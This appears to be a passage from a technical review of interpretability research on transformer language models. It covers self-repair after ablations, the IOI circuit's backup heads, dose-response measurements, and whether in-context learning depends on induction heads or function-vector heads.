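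Copy suppression, the role of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, works in the same way. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task to copy suppression.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) combined these findings into one account of repair in IOI. They ablated the heads that directly promote the correct name and divided the total repair into three parts: weaker copy suppression, changes in all other heads and MLPs, and rescaling. When they ablated the top ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the repair raised the logit difference by 0.97. Copy-suppression heads contributed 0.32 and the other heads and MLPs 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling.

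They also compared Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. The table shows the smallest and largest models after ablations that removed the same direct contribution from each.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Direct contribution removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repair from weaker copy suppression | about 0.37 | about 0.05 |
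| Repair from all sources | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Change in the logit difference | +0.05 | −0.38 |

In the smaller model, ablating heads that promote the right answer slightly improved performance. In the larger one, about three-quarters of the loss from ablating such heads reached the output. An ablation score from a small model may therefore be a poor guide to the same kind of head in a large one. The pattern also appeared in OPT, a second family of models, but only for this task, and DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter model had compensated strongly on factual recall.

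Gupta and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name rises above its final value partway through the network and then falls, while in the two largest it peaks at the output. The smaller models may rely on late suppression to correct this excess, so an ablation has more suppression to remove. Training checkpoints broadly fit this explanation, but Gupta and colleagues did not test it by intervening.

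### Every ablation as a dose

An ablation compares the network with and without a component, so it can't show whether a later component responds gradually or switches on at some threshold. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore varies the size of the intervention. It concludes that most of what researchers call self-repair is a response already present in the undamaged model.

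Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured behaviour by the verdict margin, which is the average logit of words for the right verdict minus the average for words for the wrong one. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's total effect on this measure. They call these neurons the core.

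Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint, 4, favours neither verdict. Setting the neuron to some value v on the true statement gives a dose

λ = 2 × (v − midpoint) / (own activation − partner's activation)

so that λ is +1 at the neuron's normal value of 6, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the partner's value of 2. The names for ordinary ablations then turn out to hide very different doses. Zero ablation gives 2 × (0 − 4)/4 = −2, which pushes the neuron well past the value that signals the opposite verdict. For another pair, with activations of 4.5 and 3.5, the same zero ablation gives −8. Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average if the set has equal numbers of true and false statements, but individual pairs reached 5.1 in size. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which other prompt supplies the activation.

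This may explain some of the unevenness that Rushing and Nanda found, because the same kind of ablation delivers a different dose on each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this explanation on Rushing and Nanda's data.

They then measured how much later components contributed at each dose. To choose these components without running the model, they searched its weights for directions that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "false" or "fake". Most were single neurons. For each direction r, the procedure was as follows:

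1. Hold the core at dose λ on one statement, and at the mirror-image dose on its partner.
2. Record the verdict margin on the first statement.
3. Replace r's activation with its value on the partner, and record the margin again.
4. Subtract the second margin from the first to get r's contribution, E.

A positive E means that r supports the correct verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, E changed nearly in a straight line:

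E(λ) = own + γλ

At a dose of 0, the core is identical on both statements, so "own" is what r contributes from information that reached it by other routes. The slope γ measures how strongly r responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call r a relay if γ is positive, meaning that r passes the core's signal on, and a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning that r counteracts the core.

One neuron in Mistral's last layer has an own term of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. The fitted line gives these contributions:

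| Dose to the core | The neuron's contribution |
|---|---|
| +1 (intact model) | −0.79 |
| 0 (core favours neither verdict) | −0.39 |
| −1 (core signals the opposite verdict) | about 0 |

The line shows that the neuron opposes the verdict in the intact model and opposes it less as the core's signal weakens. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.8 when the core failed, and might mistake it for a backup.

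Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff. The mix of counterweights and relays depends on how the researchers picked the directions, so it doesn't show that counterweights outnumber relays in general.

As a check, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then ran the models at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. The same components responded in the models before instruction tuning, so the coupling comes from pretraining.

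The weights partly predict the strength of a coupling. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions that each later component reads. The closer the match, the larger the slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The match doesn't indicate the slope's sign, so a researcher still has to intervene to tell a counterweight from a relay. The match also predicted each component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope.

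Rescaling explained almost none of the response. At large enough doses, many counterweights switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it, which rescaling can't cause because multiplying a contribution by a positive number doesn't change its sign. For the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues examined most closely, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, because they removed a head's output, which tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues instead swapped one value for another, which doesn't necessarily reduce it.

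### Limits of the dose result

The main experiments cover a single task, in which the model answers "true" or "false" in one word. Because there are only two possible verdicts, one number can describe every intervention on the core, but there is no such scale for a task like writing a paragraph.

The claim that 68 of 81 directions follow the law is also weaker than it sounds. A direction counted if its slope was reliable, regardless of how well a straight line fitted. The new doses lay between the old ones, where almost any smooth curve would predict well. Joining the two nearest measurements predicted the responses at these doses better than the fitted line did, and so did a quadratic curve. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test shows a smooth and roughly linear response, not that a straight line is the correct form. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the line fails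 for most directions.

A second test used the IOI circuit, where other researchers had chosen the model, the task and the components. Ahmad and colleagues took name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and gradually swapped the two names. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2, at −0.13.

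Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, was an exception. Its response fell and then rose, and a straight line explained only 41% of the variance. It appears to respond to the name movers largely through head 10.7. When the researchers treated 10.7 as part of the core, so that 10.7 could no longer respond freely, a straight line explained 97%. A component can therefore seem to break the rule because another component sits between it and the core.

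### Recruited by damage or already opposed

Researchers disagree about what the compensating components do in an intact model. Some think they are inactive until another component is ablated and then take over its function. Others think they counteract that component's effect all along and have nothing to counteract once it is ablated. *The Hydra Effect* describes toy versions of both mechanisms.

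| | Q is recruited | Q is released |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model: P + Q | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 |
| P ablated: Q alone | 1.4 | 0 |
| Change in the logit | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Self-repair | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The standard measurement gives the same result in both columns. What differs is Q's contribution in the intact model.

Neuroscientists have a related problem with lesions. Hu and colleagues compare self-repair with their zebra finch example, a 2015 experiment by Otchy and colleagues. The song region looked more important under sudden silencing than after permanent damage, because the silencing also disturbed areas downstream. This resembles downstream breakage more than self-repair, but in both cases the result combines the part's own contribution with the rest of the system's response. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, describes a similar case in eye movements, where permanent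 damage to either of two regions causes only a temporary impairment, but damage to both causes a lasting one.

The parallel is limited because brains recover by changing, while a language model's weights stay fixed during an ablation. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes finches whose song began to degrade two to five days after researchers permanently muted certain neurons, bore no resemblance to the original by day ten, and later recovered. A language model's response to an ablation is complete within the same pass through the network, so the ablation resembles sudden silencing. The nearest equivalent of a permanent lesion would be to remove a component and then continue training. Whatever a model does straight after an ablation, its weights already contained the capacity to do it. The two views differ over whether ordinary inputs use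 that capacity.

Whether damage recruits Q or releases it matters for both functional role and causal importance. If damage recruits Q, then Q plays no part in the intact model's behaviour on these prompts, and "backup" is a fair label. The total effect of ablating P, 0.6, then greatly understates what P contributes in the intact model, where it supplies the logit's full value of 2. If damage releases Q, then Q is active on every prompt and its role is to restrain P, so "backup" is the wrong label. In that case, 0.6 accurately measures what P adds once the model has reacted to it.

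There is good evidence that components oppose one another in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers write to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. When the researchers scaled one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The pattern was absent early in pretraining and developed later. It was also absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the compensation observed in that model, which is the compensation researchers have studied most.

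Other evidence favours recruitment. Rushing and Nanda report that the IOI circuit's backup heads also move names on general text. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can perform the same task, that the earliest one to detect that it is needed performs it, and that its output stops later heads from doing the same. They also note evidence against this as a general account, since the network doesn't seem to compensate for the ablation of heads that attend to the previous token or continue a repeated pattern.

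Gupta and colleagues attribute 0.32 of the repair in GPT-2 XL to weaker copy suppression and 0.51 to other components. This doesn't prove that some components reduce their opposition to the right name while others that were inactive start to support it, because the 0.51 is a net total over every other head and MLP. Both kinds of change would count towards it.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Another Mistral neuron has an own term of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093. In the intact model the two nearly cancel, so the neuron contributes almost nothing, and its contribution rises steadily as the core's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues class it as a counterweight because its slope is negative, but someone else could reasonably call it a backup that responds gradually. A linear response rules out a threshold, but it doesn't show that the component was making the model worse before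 the ablation.

### Experiments that could decide

The simplest test is to ablate the suspected backup in the intact model. Performance should stay the same if the backup is inactive and improve if it is suppressing the answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues made similar measurements for the IOI backups. Head 11.2 hurt performance when the name movers were intact and helped when they were replaced, which fits release better than recruitment. Head 10.2 had a very small positive effect that grew when the name movers were replaced, which by itself looks more like recruitment. But Ahmad and colleagues found reliable negative slopes for both heads.

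A test with small doses is more informative because it also covers neurons like the second one in Mistral, whose opposition and support cancel. If the response is already active, the component should react to the first slight weakening of the core, well within the range that ordinary text produces. A recruited component should barely change near the core's normal value and respond only once the core's signal is nearly gone. Conditional co-ablation can't make this distinction, since it compares only the presence and absence of the primary heads. Ahmad and colleagues say their account would be refuted by a component that barely responds to the core near its normal value but becomes active under ablation. They call this genuine gating and say their results don't rule it out elsewhere.

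The IOI test might not have detected a backup that switches on only when it receives no name. A neuron's activation is a single number, so its dose axis always includes zero, but a head writes a vector, and its doses can miss zero. Suppose a name mover writes (1, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 1) for "John". Every dose between −1 and +1 lies on the line between these two points, with (0.5, 0.5) at the midpoint, so the head always writes one or both names. Zero ablation gives (0, 0), which is not on the line. The backup would therefore stay off at every dose and switch on when a researcher zeroes the name movers.

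Backup head 10.6 is a good candidate. Its direct contribution tripled when Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues measured a slope of −0.012 for it, within two standard errors of zero, although they found reliable slopes for all ten heads when they computed the reference values another way. A decisive experiment would shrink the name movers' whole output towards zero in small steps, hold the rescaling factor and head 10.7 fixed, and record head 10.6's output at each step. A steady rise from the first step would mean the head already responds to the name movers in normal use, while a flat line followed by a jump would mean the ablation had activated it.

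## Components that show a mechanism the behaviour does not depend on

Redundancy and self-repair can make a working component look unimportant. The reverse mistake is to see what a component does and assume that it matters:

1. Component X visibly performs a certain operation.
2. That operation would help with a certain behaviour.
3. So the behaviour depends on X.

The conclusion of this argument can be false even when both premises are true. X may be redundant, or the model may produce the behaviour by another method. Suppose the toy network, whose output is C × min(1, A + B), had a fourth unit, D, which also outputs x but which nothing later in the network reads. Recording activations would show that D detects x as reliably as A does. But D isn't even a backup for A, because removing A and B stops the behaviour with D still in place.

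### Induction heads

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use the earlier part of a prompt to improve its later predictions, without changing its weights. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", a capable model answers "dirty", although the task is never named in the prompt.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They define an induction head as an attention head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, a model with induction heads gets better at completing "Dursleys" once the name has appeared. It also wrongly predicts "Dursley" at the first mention of "Mrs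 Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents its strongest evidence for small models. In models with attention layers but no MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning, measured by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. For larger models, the paper shows mainly that induction heads form in the same short period early in training in which this measure improves. It has no ablations for the largest models and rates the evidence for them as correlational. The paper also warns that a third change might have caused both developments, and that other mechanisms might take over later in training.

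### Measuring an operation and measuring an effect

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with another candidate, function-vector heads. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, had found that a small number of attention heads carry a signal of which task the examples demonstrate. They averaged the output of each of these heads over many prompts for one task and added the averages together to get a function vector. Inserting this vector into GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, raised its average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt contained no examples. (They tested only questions that the model could answer when it had examples.)

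To calculate the induction score, researchers give the model a random sequence of tokens twice and record where the head attends during the second copy:

induction score = average attention from the second occurrence of each token to the token that followed its first occurrence

In the sequence "lamp fox river lamp fox river", a head might give 0.7 of its attention at the second "lamp" to the first "fox", and 0.9 of its attention at the second "fox" to the first "river". Its score over those two positions would be the average, 0.8.

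The function-vector score comes from an intervention:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts whose examples correctly demonstrate a task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt with the head's output set to the average, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

function-vector score = P(correct answer, head replaced) − P(correct answer, head left alone)

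If replacing a head raises the probability of "dirty" from 0.10 to 0.16, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. Researchers then average these scores over prompts and tasks.

The induction score describes part of a head's functional role, while the function-vector score measures its causal importance. The induction score involves no intervention or task, and it covers only prefix matching, so a head can score highly without copying anything. The function-vector score measures the effect of denoising the head but doesn't show how the head produces that effect. Researchers call a head a "function-vector head" because of its effect, although the name suggests a role.

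Function-vector heads are selected for their effect on few-shot tasks, which gives them an advantage when heads are compared by how much few-shot accuracy depends on them. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing the ablations on 19 others. Even so, the comparison between induction heads and random heads seems more informative, because neither group is selected for its effect on the answer.

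### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using 45 tasks in all. Each prompt contained ten examples and a question. They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, starting with those that scored highest on one of the two measures.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different. The two lists shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. However, the scores were correlated. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of the heads in its model, so ablating the top 10% of heads by induction score also removes many function-vector heads.

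In the first ablations, which ignored this overlap, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

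The experiment spared the heads with the largest measured effects, which arguably made a small result likely. It still shows that, in the larger models, a high induction score without a high function-vector score is little evidence about whether few-shot accuracy depends on a head. It doesn't show that heads with high scores on both measures use a mechanism other than induction.

The result reversed when Yin and Steinhardt measured the token-loss difference, which Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed with scale. The two papers use "in-context learning" for two different behaviours, so they conflict less than they seem to.

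The reversal likely occurs because ordinary documents repeat themselves. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues found in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) that 31.7% of the tokens in their training data completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context. A head that copies repeated text can therefore greatly improve predictions late in a document, but it can't supply "dirty" as the opposite of "clean" if "dirty" hasn't appeared.

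Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same reversal in three models at the 3-billion-parameter scale, which they trained on the same data in the same order. One was an ordinary transformer, one grew from four layers to 36 by duplicating layers during training, and one applied a block of eight layers twice. In each model, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads, while the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads.

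However, when Kapl and colleagues ablated larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. How much a model depends on induction therefore varies with how it is built, so a result for one architecture may not hold for another.

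### Training a model to show more induction

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen the mechanism directly and then checked whether the models came to depend on it. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, some on natural text only and others on natural text mixed with artificial snippets. Each snippet contained 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens, in the original order in one mixture and in reverse in another. In a third mixture, the order of each snippet was picked at random from these two. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural examples on average, and this share fell steadily to zero. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation.

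They then ablated the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer, or an equal number of random heads, and measured the relative change in the models' average score on 19 few-shot tasks.

| Model size | Heads removed | Natural text only | Repeated snippets | Reversed snippets | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | Induction | −22.6% | −4.9% | −5.3% | −19.2% |
| 0.13B | Random | +17.0% | +7.3% | +5.3% | 0.0% |
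| 0.5B | Induction | −14.6% | −10.3% | −8.3% | −12.5% |
| 0.5B | Random | −4.2% | +3.8% | −1.2% | 0.0% |
| 1B | Induction | −19.5% | −14.5% | −12.9% | −8.7% |
| 1B | Random | −4.0% | −2.6% | +0.7% | −4.0% |

At every size, removing induction heads did the most damage to the model trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can make a mechanism visible without making it "load-bearing", that is, without making the model's performance depend on it. They suggest that the snippets may have recruited several redundant induction heads. The extra induction hardly changed scores on standard benchmarks, and at 1 billion parameters the natural-text model did best on the 19 tasks.

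The ablation results are less clear than this summary suggests. At 0.5 billion parameters, removing induction heads did 10.4 points more damage than removing random heads in the model trained on natural text, and 14.1 points more in the model trained on repeated snippets. By this comparison, the model trained on repeated snippets depended more on its induction heads. Removing random heads changed the scores by anything from −4.2% to +17.0%, which suggests a lot of noise.

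At 1 billion parameters, the snippets may not have increased induction. The natural-text model formed its induction heads in earlier layers, and 12 of the heads that Sabry and Belz selected in it had positive induction scores, compared with 6 in the model trained on repeated snippets. The natural-text model's larger drop may have come partly from losing more working induction heads. In the two smaller sizes, the snippets did make induction appear in earlier layers, but they didn't consistently improve few-shot performance. I think these results support distinguishing how visible a mechanism is from how much the behaviour depends on it, but not the stronger claim that training on natural text makes models rely more on induction.

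### Heads that represent a concept consistently

A head can also seem to play a role in a task because its output represents something the task requires. For example, a model could find opposites using a representation of "opposite" that stays the same in English and French prompts, and in open-ended and multiple-choice questions. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) looked for heads with such representations in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

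Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts for seven concepts, including antonyms, synonyms and past tenses, in three formats each. For every head, they measured how similar its outputs were on each pair of prompts. They then calculated the rank correlation between these similarities and a table with a 1 for each pair that shared a concept and a 0 for every other pair. A head scores highly if its outputs group the prompts by concept regardless of format. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector. They also ranked the heads by function-vector score, averaged over all the formats.

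The two rankings selected mostly different heads. No model had any head in the top five of both lists. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, the lists shared none of their top 20 heads and 6 of their top 100. Chance would put about 2 heads in both top-100 lists, so the two properties are somewhat related. Patching a head's output from one format into another still picked out function-vector heads and no concept heads.

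Function vectors turned out to depend heavily on format. For the same concept, a vector from open questions was nearly orthogonal to one from multiple-choice questions. Opiełka and colleagues showed what this means in practice with a prompt in which some examples gave antonyms and others gave French translations. When the final word was "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. They then added antonym vectors taken from different formats:

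| Source of the vector | Main effect of the function vector | Main effect of the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| Open questions in French | start of a French antonym +31 points | "sweet" +54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket +53 points | "sweet" +35 points |

Concept vectors can influence the answer, but only when the concept is already in the prompt. When the prompt contained no examples, they had almost no effect. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads might detect the task while function-vector heads execute it, or that concept heads might be a backup circuit.

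They also say that concept heads do not appear to drive the model's behaviour on these tasks. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the two sets of heads differ, because their patching test was a form of denoising, which can miss heads that the model depends on, such as S-inhibition head 8.6 in the IOI circuit.

### Heads that resemble human brain activity

In a later experiment, an overlapping team did remove concept heads. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. They had recordings of people's brain activity and eye movements during a picture version of the task. For each head, they measured how much its outputs differed between each pair of the eight patterns, and compared these differences with those in the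 brain recordings. They counted a head as brain-like if its differences followed the human ones.

How brain-like a head was had almost no correlation with its function-vector score (average rank correlation 0.017). The researchers then zeroed heads in order of each score and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing the same number of random heads. The table also includes repetition heads, which attend to symbols that recur in the pattern, and novelty heads, which attend to a symbol that occurs only once. The researchers found both groups among the brain-like heads of Llama-3.1-70B and then looked for them in every model.

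| Heads removed first | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain-like | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Repetition | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Novelty | at most 0.3 points | – |

Concept heads matter here, but less than function-vector heads. This is a good reason not to treat a low patching score as proof that a head has no causal role, though it doesn't refute Opiełka and colleagues' result, because the tasks differ.

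Novelty heads are the clearest case of a visible mechanism with little importance. Removing 800 heads from Llama-3.1-70B, starting with the most novelty-like, lowered its accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads usually lowered it to below 50%. Yet in all 17 models, the attention of novelty heads followed the positions where people looked. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that occurs only once is also the correct answer, so a researcher who looked only at attention could easily conclude that these heads find the answer. Function-vector heads attended to the same symbol in those five patterns, so where a head attends doesn't show whether the model uses its output.

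Removing novelty heads did less damage than removing random heads, but this doesn't show that novelty heads are useless or harmful, because a random sixth of a model's heads will include about a sixth of its function-vector heads. The random sets also didn't match the novelty heads by layer, and Pinier and colleagues note that other heads may have compensated for the removed ones.

They also removed 130 repetition heads from Llama-3.1-70B, which lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. A classifier that read the outputs of later concept heads still identified the pattern every time, so the model performed worse even though the information it needed was present.

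### Inputs and training stages that the tests leave out

A component that doesn't matter in one test may matter in another. Induction heads matter when a model has to repeat things in order. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues gave models 500 words in random order and then repeated one from the middle of the list. Several of the models were most likely to continue with the word that had followed it. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, that word's probability was 0.42% with one induction head removed and 0.02% with 100 removed. Removing random heads instead usually raised this probability. In a second test, models saw lists of 14 letters, each list followed by a copy, and had to copy a new list. Removing induction heads harmed performance more than removing random heads.

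Some tasks that involve repetition may not depend on induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that ablating three of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B improved the model's performance on tasks about surface patterns such as repetition and recursion.

No set of tests can rule out that a head matters on some other input. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge this about novelty heads, even though removing them did less damage than removing random heads on seven of eight further tasks, and no more on the eighth. A possible role elsewhere is a good reason not to conclude that a head does nothing, but it doesn't show that the behaviour being studied depends on that head. Few-shot accuracy on Yin and Steinhardt's tasks can be largely independent of a head that is essential for copying a list.

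A component might also matter during training but not afterwards. In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had begun with high induction scores, which then declined. No head showed the reverse change. They conjecture that induction helps models learn the function-vector mechanism. If so, few-shot learning would have needed induction heads to develop, even if ablating them in the finished model had little effect. Alternatively, they suggest, these heads may perform induction along with something else, and their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied.

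Şahin and colleagues tested the importance of this early stage by training a 1-billion-parameter model with no training signal for predicting tokens that completed a pair already seen in the context. This greatly weakened copying. After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model and 93.5% for one that lost the same number of training signals at random positions. By the end of training, only one of its 128 heads had ever reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads lowered the logit of the token they should have copied.

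The model with weakened copying still learned from examples. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, its average accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. In some of these tasks the right answer may appear among the examples, so a model can gain by copying. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such examples, the model with weakened copying scored higher than the normal model, 22.1% against 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed, and few-shot performance still depended on them.

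This is strong evidence that few-shot learning does not need the sudden, widespread formation of induction heads seen in normal training. The evidence against any developmental role for induction is weaker, because some prefix matching remained and one strong head may be enough. Accuracy was also low in both models, and most results come from a single training run of each.

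## Components that matter for a reason other than the one assigned

Removing an attention head can ruin a model's arithmetic even if the head doesn't do arithmetic. For damage to a behavior to support the claim that the removed component computes it, three conditions must hold, and each can fail: the damage must come from losing what the component itself supplies, it must be specific to that behavior, and the component must supply the computation rather than something the computation needs.

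The damage from ablating a component may instead come from the replacement value. If zero ablation does far more damage than mean ablation, later components probably needed a constant from it rather than information about the input. Optimal ablation reduces the harm from misleading values but may not eliminate it, because every constant may convey some information to later components, as Li and Janson acknowledge.

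Removing a component may also damage many behaviours at once, because the component keeps activations in the range in which later layers work properly, as unit C does in the toy network. Comparing the damage with the effect of removing random components helps to test this explanation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that zeroing five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school mathematics problems by only about 6%, far less than zeroing the five most important heads did.

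It is harder to rule out that a component supplies context. A head might carry the information that the question is about clock times, or that the answer should be a number. Without that head, the arithmetic would fail, even though the head does no arithmetic itself.

### Four kinds of evidence

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) separates four kinds of evidence that researchers often combine when they assign a role to a head.

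| Evidence | Test | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Zero the head's output | The behaviour depends on the head |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier on the head's output | Information about the task is readable there |
| Same-prompt repair | Ablate the head, then restore its original activation at some positions | The positions at which the model needs the head |
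| Cross-prompt transfer | Move the head's activation into a prompt that asks for a different operation | The head carries the operation in a form that works in a new context |

Quirke calls this an evidence ladder, although passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the next. The experiments used Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, number comparisons, digit properties, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. For each model and prompt type, Quirke looked for heads whose removal hurt performance on that type more than on any other, and grouped the top five into a set. The set was cleanly selective in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type.

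Clock arithmetic in Qwen looked like a strong case. Zeroing the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats (units of the natural logarithm), dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest effect on any other type of prompt was 0.486 nats. A classifier could also identify the type of prompt from the outputs of heads selected this way. The leading head, 0.0, seemed to have its effect while the model processed the question. Restoring its activation in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%.

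This head seems to carry broad information about the prompt its activation came from, rather than the operation that prompt asks for. If it carried the instruction to add, moving its activation from "What time is it 3 hours after 4:00?" to "What time is it 3 hours before 4:00?" should push the model from 1:00 towards 7:00. Quirke's patches of this kind raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, but the increase was 1.338 nats when both prompts asked for the same operation. The patches also raised the log-probability of other candidate answers, including impossible ones.

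The damage figures are for all five heads, but the repair and transfer figures are for head 0.0 alone. Patching all five showed the same pattern, with a rise of 1.328 nats compared with 1.600 for the control.

The main comparison included eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests, and all eight failed the fourth. Restoring one head in Mistral repaired all of the damage to date questions, but moving its activation to another prompt changed the log-probability of the relevant answer by only 0.001 nats. Restoring a head in Llama repaired 95% of the damage to comparison questions, but moving its activation pushed the answer in the wrong direction.

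Arithmetic in Qwen shows how a necessary head can be mislabeled. Removing head 23.12 caused most of the damage in that set, and restoring it at the answer positions reversed all of its share of the damage. Removing it lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on a larger set of 120 arithmetic prompts, but also by 10.0 points on another type of prompt. Quirke describes it as a head that supports the answer late in the process, a better description than "arithmetic head".

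Decodability gave little reason to single out any of these heads, because random heads from the same layers distinguished the prompt types at least as well.

### What the failed transfers leave open

A failed transfer means little unless the method can detect a successful one, so Quirke tested the method on known cases. When the prompt left the task unstated, adding a function vector to Qwen's activations raised success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite, a condition closer to the main experiments.

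Quirke also trained three small transformers to add and subtract single digits. One developed a compact representation of the requested operation, and intervening on it switched the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two formed no such representation, so Quirke could not use them to test the method. Neither check shows that the method would detect an operation carried by an attention head in a large model with a competing instruction.

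Another experiment used expressions such as (a + b) × c in Qwen. The inner operation was easy to read from the residual stream, but adding the direction for the other operation never produced that operation's answer in 32 trials each way. The true success rate each way is therefore below about 11%, with 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker for one of the two swaps, where the intervention hardly affected the output. A similar test in Llama failed its validity checks before any intervention.

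The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and most of the main results lack confidence intervals. Quirke leaves open the possibility that MLPs, directions in the residual stream or groups of heads carry a portable representation of an operation in these models.

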